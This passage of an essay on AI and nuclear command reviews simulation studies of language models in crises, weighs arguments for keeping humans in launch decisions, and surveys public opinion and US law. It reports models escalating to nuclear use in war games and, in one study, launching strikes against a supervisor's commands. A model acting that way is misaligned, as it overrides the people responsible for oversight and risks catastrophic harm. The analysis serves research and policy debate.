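The best-known early study of how language models behave in such crises is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues. They had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, each run a group of eight invented nations over fourteen simulated days. The scenarios included an invasion and a cyberattack, and the models could choose actions ranging from messages and trade agreements to nuclear strikes. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, all five escalated significantly at the start. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear ones. A policy brief on the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) also cites earlier research in which war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear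 use.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with more than a hundred national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. Whether the models were more aggressive on the rest depended partly on how the researchers ran them, such as whether a model simulated a discussion among the players or just announced a team's moves. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and the models failed to reflect the players' different backgrounds. Later papers often cite this study as showing that models are more aggressive than experts, which overstates its findings. Players also had no nuclear options.

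Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models in 2025, including OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before it answers. According to Fujimoto and Benz, some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. If that result holds up, it is more worrying than escalation alone, because a state could more easily tolerate a model that gives aggressive advice than one that disobeys orders.

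### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the study that drew the most attention. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all, across seven scenarios that included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a feared first strike.

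On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender through protests, conventional war and nuclear threats to an all-out attack on cities. Payne showed the models verbal descriptions of the options but hid the numerical values he had given them. The table shows how far each model escalated in its fourteen games.

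| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of threats against cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which means striking military targets. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear moves only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

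GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a series of tactical strikes just before the deadline. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. Even so, a government that had tested this model only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

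### How much the rules explain

The 95% figure was widely repeated, but with different meanings. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the announcement from King's College London, applied it to threats of nuclear strikes. Payne's paper applies it to tactical use and, separately, to games in which both sides made nuclear signals. The figure for use may be slightly high, because Payne's scale places a threat to destroy cities above an actual tactical strike. A model that made the threat without firing anything therefore still passed the level he counts as use. He notes that such threats came before any nuclear use three times. If those were three separate games in which nobody went on to fire, the true share would be 81%.

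A bigger problem is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, so using one also made later threats more valuable. The models were shown which side was gaining territory, though not the underlying numbers. Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. A model that fired after reading this was arguably following its instructions.

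Accidents added to the escalation. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents never made an action milder, and counts 46 of them in the 21 games. They produced two of the three all-out wars, both credited to GPT-5.2, which had chosen less extreme actions each time. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, once, in the first-strike scenario. The post also notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or higher in at most 11% of its actions.

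The criticism is fair, and Payne discloses the accidents himself, but it doesn't explain all of the models' behavior. The three models played under the same rules and behaved quite differently, and no accident prevented a losing player from offering a small concession. Payne thinks training on human ratings may have made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, though still willing to under enough pressure. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records.

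*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests another cause. Language models learn from published writing, and the classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private. A model trained on this record would get a distorted picture of how leaders think. Panda and Reddie admit that this is informed guesswork. If they are right, this difference between people and machines would not be permanent, because developers could change the behaviour by changing what models learn from.

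### The same model in a different test

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Payne's tournament on later models, but a different test in August 2026 gave very different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy, with 76 scenarios about escalation. The researchers varied which nuclear-armed state the model was advising, sometimes added a sentence or two to raise the pressure, and asked every question five times.

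Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about escalation. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which reached the level of nuclear use in most of Payne's games but hardly ever recommended it here. A game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, while a single question gives it only one. The rules and the pressure also differed, so it would be a mistake to treat either figure as the model's natural rate of nuclear use.

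The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and in 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Across all the models, the share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31% when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. This gap could reflect real differences in doctrine, as Jensen and colleagues point out, but it also means a model tested as an American adviser might behave differently when advising another country. Language may matter too. Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) as showing that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

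A more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained, and a consistency test would not detect a mistake that a model makes every time. Gemini was the most consistent model tested, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Another game shows how strongly the rules can shape such numbers. In *Age of LLM* (2026), language models compete in a strategy game where they can build an economy, a missile silo and an army. In one large set of games, 78% included a nuclear launch, usually between turns 16 and 23. Launching was the simple way to win, whereas winning with tanks required a plan over several turns that only three models managed to carry out. *Age of LLM* calls the lack of deterrence "largely mechanical", so the 78% is poor evidence that AI is bloodthirsty.

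### What a game without consequences can show

No model in these games could kill anyone or lose anything, and people in war games know the same is true of them. Payne suggests that real leaders showed restraint, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, partly out of fear, which a model presumably lacks. He also suggests that human restraint may only look strong because no crisis has yet tested it severely enough. The false alarms may not have been severe enough tests either.

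Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, not people. That makes the games less useful to a historian or a general, but we need data about models to answer this question. In one respect, a simulation may even be better evidence about a program than about a person. A president in a real crisis is in a different physical and emotional state from a player in a seminar room, whereas a program might receive much the same text in both settings. That similarity would not hold if the program could distinguish a test from a real crisis, or if a working system added instructions and data that the test left out.

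The games can show that a behavior is possible and which changes affect the answers. After Payne's tournament, nobody can safely assume that a model that is cautious in one setting will stay cautious under a deadline. But the games can't establish how often a machine would launch in a real crisis, as the gap between 95% of games and under 2% of answers shows.

They also provide little evidence on whether people would do better, because neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios. The available comparisons are rough and reflect poorly on people. In one version of the survey by Slovic and colleagues, half of the respondents preferred a nuclear strike on Iran to a ground war in which many Americans would die. In the war games of Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, some of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command launched a nuclear attack. These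 scenarios differed too much from the models' to support a ranking, but anyone who claims that people are more restrained than language models would have to explain these results.

The games also did not test the skill that mattered in 1960, 1979 and 1983, when officers had to decide whether a report of an attack was true. Payne's players learned what the other side had done and only had to choose a response. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice format offered no way to ask for more information, as Slemon and the officers at NORAD had done. A useful experiment would give people and models the same stream of warning data, some of it false, and let both ask questions before deciding.

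### What better AI would change

As AI improves, several parts of the prudential argument get weaker. Better programs should recognise more false alarms with natural or technical causes, such as reflections, failed parts and perhaps old training tapes. Current programs can already take account of political context that the computers of 1960 and 1983 didn't have. Developers may also be able to reduce the tendency to escalate in war games, since it varies so much with the model, the instructions and the language used. A case against machines that rests only on their poor judgement or their tendency to escalate will probably fail eventually.

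Rare errors remain hard to test for. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. A simulator could run that many in a day, but only of situations its designers had thought of, and nobody had thought to simulate the Moon's effect on the radar at Thule. Fujimoto and Benz state that there is no method of verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Nobody can test a president 30,000 times either, so any claim that machines have become safer than people at this task would have to rest on something other than a record of performance.

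The risk that machines will share flaws is a clearer reason to keep people involved. Suppose three officers must each confirm an attack, and each has a 10% chance of accepting a given false alarm. If their errors are unrelated, all three will accept it one time in 1,000. Three copies of a program with the same 10% error rate and the same blind spot would all accept it one time in ten. Officers who trained at the same school and read the same screen aren't fully independent either, but Petrov attributed his doubts partly to his own background, and another officer on duty that night might have judged the alarm differently. If rival states built their systems on similar models or trained them on similar simulations, those systems could also share a flaw, and one odd event could set off alarms on both sides.

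Deception differs from accidental error, such as sunlight fooling a satellite, because an enemy looks for flaws to exploit. A hostile government, or a group that wanted two other countries to fight, could design false data to resemble an attack, or disguise a real attack as a fault that the system had learned to ignore. If it obtained a copy of the software, it could try thousands of variations in private until one worked. A better program would be harder to fool, but the attacker would have better programs too. People are also easy to deceive, as the history of surprise attack shows, but an attacker can't copy the officer on duty and test deceptions on the copy.

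Requiring a person's agreement can make launch decisions safer even if people are much less reliable judges than machines. If a program wrongly confirms one false warning in 1,000, and a person wrongly accepts one in ten of those, requiring both to agree cuts the rate to one in 10,000. The benefit depends on the person judging independently, which automation bias makes difficult, and the state must accept that the person will sometimes refuse to respond to a real attack. A country with missile submarines at sea can tolerate that risk. The LessWrong post proposes the reverse, an AI system that could veto a launch people wanted but could never start or escalate one. A state could adopt both vetoes.

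The strongest practical argument for human control is therefore that requiring a person's consent adds a check against mistaken launches. The argument that people decide well is weak. Even the argument for consent weakens as programs improve. If a program wrongly confirmed only one false warning in a million, the same human check would prevent fewer than one mistaken launch per million false warnings. A government afraid of losing its forces in a first strike might then worry more about a person refusing to fire when the warning is real.

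## Does the norm need a ground of principle?

Suppose engineers build a launch system that makes fewer mistakes than any national leader. It rarely treats a false alarm as an attack or misses a real one. Experts from several countries have tested it for years, and even its opponents accept the results. No such system exists, and it would be very hard to prove that one was this good. But imagining one shows what would be left of the case for human control without its most familiar argument, which is that machines make too many mistakes.

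The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The norm requires a person to make any decision to launch nuclear weapons.
2. Suppose the only reason for this is that machines make more launch errors than people do.
3. A machine that makes fewer errors removes the reason.
4. From then on only habit supports the norm, so a norm that is to outlast better machines needs some other ground.

The conclusion follows, but the other ground need not be one of principle, because some prudential reasons have little to do with how often a machine errs. For example, copies of one program share its blind spots, and a rival can't check what the program does. A defender of automation could add to the story that nobody can hack the system and that rivals trust it, but each addition makes the story less like any situation a government will face. Still, a norm with only prudential support gets weaker whenever one of these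 additions comes true.

The test case also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an error. In the earlier calculation, launching on a false alarm was 100 times as bad as waiting through a real attack, so a launch made sense only if the chance of attack was above about 99%. With a ratio of 1,000 to one, the chance would have to be above 99.9%. Testing can't show which ratio is right, because the choice is a judgement about how much harm a country may risk doing to others to protect itself. A pacifist would count every launch as an error and want a system that never fires. Somebody has to choose the ratio, however good the machine is. But a leader could choose it years in advance, so this doesn't establish that a person must decide at the moment of launch.

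### Somebody to answer for the deaths

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We hold people responsible for what a machine does if they could foresee its behaviour and control it. When a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

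Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that the programmers of an autonomous weapon can't fairly be blamed, because they may have warned the army about its limits and because it makes its own choices. Nor can the commander, who didn't pick the target. Holding the machine responsible doesn't work either, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it. He concludes that using such a weapon is wrong, and a lower error rate would not change his conclusion.

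The argument carries over to nuclear launch only in part. A commander who sends a robot to search a town doesn't know whom it will kill, whereas a leader who switches on an automatic launch system knows what it will destroy and under what conditions. In 1971 the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to a bedroom door in an empty farmhouse, where it wounded a trespasser. They weren't there when the gun went off, but it was clear that they were responsible. A leader who turned on an automatic launch system would likewise be responsible for what it did. A gap in responsibility might open if the system had learned for itself what an attack looks like and launched in response to something nobody had foreseen, though even then the leader would have knowingly taken that risk.

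A human decision doesn't guarantee much accountability either. A president who launched on a false warning after six minutes could reasonably blame the warning, and the courts might not survive to try him. Responsibility is therefore a good reason to require that a named person answer for adopting and activating a launch system, but a weaker reason to require that a person approve each launch.

### The dignity of the people killed

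Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the best-known argument from dignity in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He wanted a human being to make any decision to kill and to take moral responsibility for each life lost. He called the question of whether machines may make that decision overriding, because if they may not, no degree of technical skill could justify letting them. A year earlier, Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, had compared killing in war with sentencing in court. We expect a human judge to consider each defendant, however consistent a computer's sentences might be, and Asaro thought people facing death in war have a similar claim to be considered by another person.

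Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist, examined these claims in 2019. She found that people use "dignity" in several senses, and that autonomous weapons can violate it in some of them. Other weapons and technologies can too, so the objection isn't specific to autonomous weapons. She advised opponents of autonomous weapons to use several kinds of objection rather than rely on dignity alone.

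Her criticism applies with even more force to nuclear weapons. A sniper can look at his target and decide not to shoot. Nobody considers the inhabitants of a city one by one before destroying it, and the psychic numbing that Slovic describes suggests that nobody could. If killing people without considering them as individuals violates their dignity, a nuclear strike on a city does so whether a human or a machine orders it. Dying by nobody's decision may be a further insult, but it seems a small one beside the destruction of the city. If we accept the argument from dignity, it is a reason to abolish nuclear weapons, but it offers little help in deciding who should control them until then.

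### The right to decide

Being better at judging attacks doesn't give a machine the right to decide whether a country goes to war. A surgeon may know far better than her patient which operation he needs, but she still needs his consent. The political scientist Robert Dahl made a related argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He used "guardianship" to mean rule by people who claim superior knowledge, and he thought Americans had in effect handed nuclear policy to guardians. He objected that nuclear decisions depend on moral judgements and on weighing risks, for which technical expertise doesn't qualify anyone. The perfect launch system is also a guardian in this sense, but one that voters can't question or remove from office.

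This argument applies better to nuclear launch than to battlefield robots, because a launch can put a whole population's survival at stake within an hour. Whether to risk that survival for an ally or accept defeat instead is a political question, with no correct answer for a machine to find.

The main difficulty is that a legitimate government can delegate. American presidents gave generals advance permission to use nuclear weapons, and a parliament could pass a law approving an automatic system. If the voters supported that law, it would be odd to call the result illegitimate. A defender of human control can reply that deciding in advance is different from deciding at the time, because nobody knows beforehand how the war will begin or whether the enemy will offer a truce. In Britain, for example, each prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the missile submarines what to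 do if an attack has destroyed the government. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating and leaving the decision to the commander. These letters are also instructions given in advance, but a human commander would read them in circumstances that the prime minister couldn't foresee.

The argument is also awkward for the governments that might use it, because it gives no support to a dictator's control of his arsenal, and even an elected leader has no mandate from the people his missiles would kill. Americans do not seem especially attached to the president's sole authority to launch. AP-NORC (2026) found in February that 59% had little or no trust in Donald Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons, against 27% who had a great deal or quite a bit. In a June 2025 survey by the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst, only 32% wanted the president to keep the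 power to launch alone. Among Americans with military training, support for that power fell by ten percentage points during the fighting with Iran that month. None of this supports giving the decision to a machine. People who distrust a single leader may instead want more people involved, and an argument from political authority would support that too.

### The power to refuse

A person ordered to launch can refuse, and a leader can change his mind. In an article for the journal *Survival*, the political scientist Nathan Orlando treats such human "imperfections" as a safeguard. According to the summary by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, he thinks doubt, fear and caution keep deterrence stable because deterrence depends on time, communication and the chance to reassess the situation. He expects a purely rational approach to end in catastrophe.

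In this form, the argument still depends on results. If hesitation prevents wars, engineers could build in a delay or a high threshold for firing. The system in the test case also already does better than people. Orlando concedes to supporters of automation that an attacker is less likely to attack if it suspects that retaliation will come without conscience or hesitation. He calls this a modified "madman theory", after the idea that a leader can gain by seeming irrational.

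One argument for human control doesn't depend on results. Someone who wants to kill millions of people should need other people's help, and each of them should be able to refuse. A ruler with an automatic arsenal needs no such help once it is switched on. Needing help limits a ruler's power, and that limit has value even if nobody ever refuses, just as a jury's freedom to acquit matters even where most juries convict. A more accurate machine doesn't weaken this argument, because it still removes the people who could refuse.

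However, nuclear forces are designed to leave very little room for refusal. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an American officer training for a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off missile duty and later discharged him. Crews who only compare codes do little to restrain a leader. A government that valued their power to refuse would have to protect officers like Hering, and it would worry about existing procedures almost as much as about AI.

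### People who would die because of the rule

Each of these arguments implies that people should accept a human decision even if a machine would make a safer one. To use invented numbers, suppose that the chance of a mistaken launch is 1% per decade with a leader in charge and 0.2% with the machine, and that the resulting war would kill 100 million people. The expected deaths per decade are one million with the leader and 200,000 with the machine. Insisting on a human therefore adds 800,000 expected deaths per decade, and none of the victims would have agreed to die to keep the decision in human hands.

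Aviation has faced a small version of this choice. In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The automatic warning system told the Russian crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. International rules now require pilots to follow the warning system when it conflicts with the controller. Hardly anyone thinks this rule insults human dignity. Jordan Schneider made a similar point about nuclear launches in his ChinaTalk interview, wondering how much better he should feel that "a human being with white blood cells" would make the final decision.

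A defender of human control can reply that airlines test their warning systems against many real encounters, and that a collision kills hundreds of people, not millions. Both replies are fair, but they are prudential. A defender who relies on principle has to accept the 800,000 expected deaths or name a number of deaths at which the rule no longer applies. Many people who believe in moral rules hold that even a serious rule has such a limit. That position is respectable, but it means that the numbers matter and that a good enough machine could reach the limit.

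A principled ground also does not guarantee that governments will comply. American officials broke even the ban on torture after 2001, and in the survey experiments many people set aside their aversion to nuclear use once a strike seemed useful.

Asking for agreement on a principle could also be a diplomatic mistake, because each candidate would be hard to accept for some of the states whose support matters.

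| Ground | What a government would have to accept | Who would find it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Its leader can be called to account for a launch | States whose leaders answer to no court or parliament |
| Dignity | Nobody may kill people without considering them as individuals | Every state that plans nuclear strikes on populated areas |
| Political authority | Only a government that its people can remove may decide | States without free elections |
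| Refusal | Officers may decline to launch | Every state that relies on crews to obey promptly |

Mexico's resolution of 2025 asked for agreement on none of these, and still no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

### A rule that allows no exceptions

One middle position keeps the rule absolute in practice but justifies it by its effects over many years. Lawyers use "bright-line rule" for a rule that is easy to apply and leaves no room for case-by-case judgement. Thomas Schelling observed that "no gas" is a simple limit for two armies to recognise, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. "No automatic launch" is likewise easier to recognise than "no automatic launch until the system is good enough".

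A government can never know that it is in the test case, where supporters of automation will say the rule should bend. It will know only that its own engineers, working in secret and perhaps under pressure from a rival, have told it so. Suppose that a system as good as they claim cuts the risk of a mistaken launch from 1% to 0.2% per decade, and that one that isn't raises it to 5%. A good system then lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points and a bad one raises it by 4, so automation reduces the risk on average only if more than five in six approved systems are good. A government that doubts it could pick good systems that reliably should follow the rule every time, even though it will sometimes turn down a system that would have saved lives.

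This is still a prudential ground, because it depends on consequences. But they are the consequences of having a rule, so the argument can give a government reason to keep the rule even in a case where breaking it would have turned out better. In that respect it works like a principle. Improvements in AI also weaken it less than they weaken the simple argument from error, since it depends on how well governments judge their machines and not only on how good the machines are. The argument would fail if inspectors learned to tell good systems from bad ones nearly every time.

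A bright line also has to be visible, and the promise about "critical" actions does not provide one. This argument therefore best fits the narrow rule that no missile is launched unless a person orders it at the time. That rule would not prevent human control from being merely nominal.

### The reasons that governments and churches give

Governments have seldom explained why a human should decide. The American pledge of 2022 appears among assurances about accidents, which suggests a practical reason, and General Karakaev explicitly gave a practical reason. Otherwise, governments have mostly addressed who is in charge. Britain, France and the United States promised human control of "sovereign decisions". American legislation of 2024, as Kimball quotes it, protects the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Russia's report to the treaty conference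 of 2026 refers to "strict oversight at the level of the country's highest military and political leadership". India's statement at the UN in 2025 also concerned who decides.

None of these texts mentions the people a strike would kill. They come closest to the argument from authority, in a version every government can accept because it treats whoever holds power as the proper person to decide. This is not quite a moral principle and may simply reflect a leader's wish that nothing happen without him. But that wish is fairly durable, and better software does not satisfy it.

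Campaigners also argue mainly from risk. Speaking to Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo in July 2026, Kimball acknowledged that the few people with sole authority to order a launch might behave irrationally. He concluded that "we cannot allow computer hallucinations to complicate the equation". A supporter of automation could reply that if leaders may be irrational and programs can be stopped from hallucinating, the worry about leaders is a reason to use the programs. Kimball also called for accountability and democratic oversight, and this reply has less force against those demands.

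The Catholic Church argues from principle. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. His successor, Leo XIV, signed an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, on 15 May 2026. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". In paragraph 194, which Kimball quoted in his speech, Leo rejects "the widespread yet erroneous belief that nuclear deterrence is an indispensable prerequisite for security".

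That paragraph puts the Church in an unusual position among supporters of human control. Francis had already declared in Hiroshima in 2019 that even possessing nuclear weapons is immoral. Under this teaching, a president who orders a nuclear strike does wrong, however freely and carefully he decides. The Church and the Pentagon can both insist that a human must make the decision, but the Church thinks the human must always decide against launching.

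### What surveys show about people's reasons

Schwartz and Horowitz's British surveys appear to be the only ones so far on automated nuclear launch, and they didn't ask whether it would be wrong to let a machine decide. The evidence on people's reasons comes from surveys about other weapons and other uses of AI.

*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, found that 79% of Americans agreed that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The word "always" suggests a principle, but 75% also agreed that AI isn't yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. That is a practical reason, and it would no longer apply if AI became reliable enough. At least 54% must have agreed with both statements, but these percentages don't show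 how many of them would still say "always" in that case.

Answers also depend on the wording. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted for ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, asked 2,200 adults two similar questions in March. On the first, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and 11% disagreed. On the second, 57% were against AI weapons ever deciding by themselves to take a life and 29% were in favour. Some people evidently like human judgement but can imagine exceptions, or didn't read the questions closely.

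Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons is conditional. In a Gallup survey, 48% of Americans opposed developing them and 39% supported it, but support rose to 53% if other countries developed them first. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* summarises an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries reacted in similar ways to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, which someone who objected purely on principle wouldn't need.

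Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026) tried to measure principled objections separately. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Britain and France. Three statements tested for such objections, one of them being that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Respondents then rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from reading satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units by itself. That last system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain.

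Principled opposition made almost no difference to people's views of military AI in general. It did lower support for the fully autonomous system (a standardised effect of −0.17), but the belief that AI benefits society raised support about four times as much (0.74). Surprisingly, people who saw AI as risky were also more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them fear falling behind a rival, though a one-time survey can't confirm this. These results suggest that opposition to autonomous killing might soften as people find AI more useful in daily life. It is unknown whether the same holds for nuclear launch, since none of the six uses involved nuclear weapons.

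A moral objection to a weapon can rest on its practical effects, so people don't divide neatly into those with moral reasons and those with practical ones. In *Morally opposed*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) separate the question of whether people hold their views on autonomous weapons as moral convictions from the question of whether those views concern the nature of the weapons or their results. In two American surveys, they found that moral conviction was common but that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. A person can feel a strong moral objection to autonomous weapons because they might kill civilians, and drop it on learning that they kill fewer. Reasons for rejecting nuclear weapons are similarly mixed. When another UMass Amherst survey asked for the most important reasons never to use them, people most often chose environmental catastrophe and indiscriminate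 harm to civilians, which are moral concerns about the consequences of use.

The closest match to the test case comes from medicine. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would want a human involved in reading their medical scans even if the AI tool had been proven more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interprets this as a wish for a second opinion and a sign of distrust in AI. If he is right, the preference may not rest on principle, since a second opinion can be useful even from a less accurate reader. Distrust is also widespread. YouGov (2026) found in July that 73% of Americans didn't trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did.

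A better survey would tell one group that the launch system makes more mistakes than a president and another that it makes fewer, then ask both whether the machine may decide. Equal opposition in the two groups would suggest that people support the norm on principle. Officers and officials would be the most useful people to ask, because they have more influence on a launch system than the public does. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at two American war colleges, but it asked what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Trust is mainly an expectation about how well something will work, so it can't settle whether they think a machine should be allowed to decide at all.

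### Agreeing on the rule and not on the reasons

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people accept a result without agreeing on why it is right. Someone who believes that humans have duties to nature can support the same endangered species law as someone who thinks an obscure plant might yield a medicine. The philosopher Jacques Maritain had observed something similar in the late 1940s, while the UN was preparing its declaration of human rights. He reported that people from violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

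The human-control norm already works like this. A Russian general, the Pope and the Pentagon would never agree on the purpose of nuclear weapons, but all of them can accept that a machine shouldn't decide to use them, without first settling the argument about dignity. Sunstein also saw such agreements as a form of mutual respect, because they don't require people to give up their deepest beliefs. The norm must include rival nuclear powers, and this seems the only realistic way for them to agree.

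Leaving the reasons for the norm unstated helped governments agree in 2022, but it makes it harder for them to define "critical" actions now. When a rule is unclear, people interpret it by going back to their reasons for it, and different reasons support different interpretations. Someone who worries about errors might let a more accurate program assess an attack warning, while someone who cares about responsibility would want a person to understand that assessment well enough to answer for it.

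The other drawback is a greater risk of defection. Suppose four governments each have one reason for human control, all different, and each reason has a 20% chance of failing over some period. If the failures are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one government loses its reason. If all four relied on the same single reason, the chance would be only 20%, although all of them would lose it together. Variety among governments is a doubtful advantage for this norm, because one automated arsenal is enough to endanger everyone. If each government instead held all four reasons and needed only one, the chance would fall to about one in 600. Real failures wouldn't be independent, since a frightening war could undermine several reasons at once, but the number of reasons each government has still matters a good deal.

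The norm therefore needs every nuclear-armed state to have at least one reason, and preferably more, that would still hold if machines improved. The states don't all have to share the same principle. An elected government can combine the argument from authority with a bright-line rule. An autocrat may have no use for the argument from authority, but he can accept a bright-line rule, and he probably doesn't want a machine to start a war without his approval.

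## What would make the norm harder to abandon?

A government that has several good reasons to keep humans in control can lose power to one that has none, or change its mind during a war. Legislators, diplomats and campaigners have proposed safeguards against this. The table compares them on whether they would bind a successor government, whether other states could detect a breach, and whether they would still work during a reported missile attack.

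| Safeguard | Binds a successor? | Can other states see a breach? | Works in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | Until legislators repeal it | Hardly, though the country's own legislators might | Only if it has stopped anyone building the system |
| Joint declaration by the five recognised powers | Politically, not legally | No | Hardly |
| Binding treaty | Until the state withdraws | Not by inspecting software | Only if it has stopped anyone building the system |
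| Regular reports to experts | No, but silence would be awkward | They can see a missing report, but not a false one | No |
| Physical separation of warning and launch | Until someone reconnects the systems | Perhaps, with inspectors on site | Yes, against a launch by machine |
| Promise not to launch on warning | No | No | Doubtful |
| Removal of silo missiles | For years | Yes, by satellite | Yes, against pressure to fire early |

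The safeguards that hold up best in a crisis are changes to equipment. Laws and promises are easier to obtain, and they can still discourage a government from building an automatic launch system.

### What American law says so far

The best-documented attempts to write the norm into law are American. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House, one of them a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control", according to the summary in AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023) links the bill to a burst of activity in Congress after rapid advances in AI.

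A ban on spending can be a strong tool, because American officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has denied them can in theory go to prison. This gives an officer a personal reason to refuse. But the bill's stated purpose concerned launching, and nobody would investigate a spending violation after a nuclear launch. A ban on money for building and testing an autonomous launch system would take effect much earlier. Twenty Democrats and five Republicans co-sponsored the House bill, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without enacting it.

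Congress passed a weaker provision in December 2024, in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the yearly law that sets defence policy. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, from an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The provision declares it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It gives three examples of what to protect: the functioning of the weapons, the checks that an order comes from the proper authority, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

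This is a statement of policy. Congress wrote "should", forbade no particular act, set no penalty and required no report. An official who ignored the section would probably face criticism but no legal consequences. The section also covers a different part of the process from the sentence Biden and Xi had affirmed a month earlier. That sentence reserved the decision for humans but didn't mention its execution. Congress assumed the president would decide and called for human action in carrying out the decision.

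The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the section, announced in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision ensured human control of the final authorisation, although its wording, "should", is too weak to ensure that.
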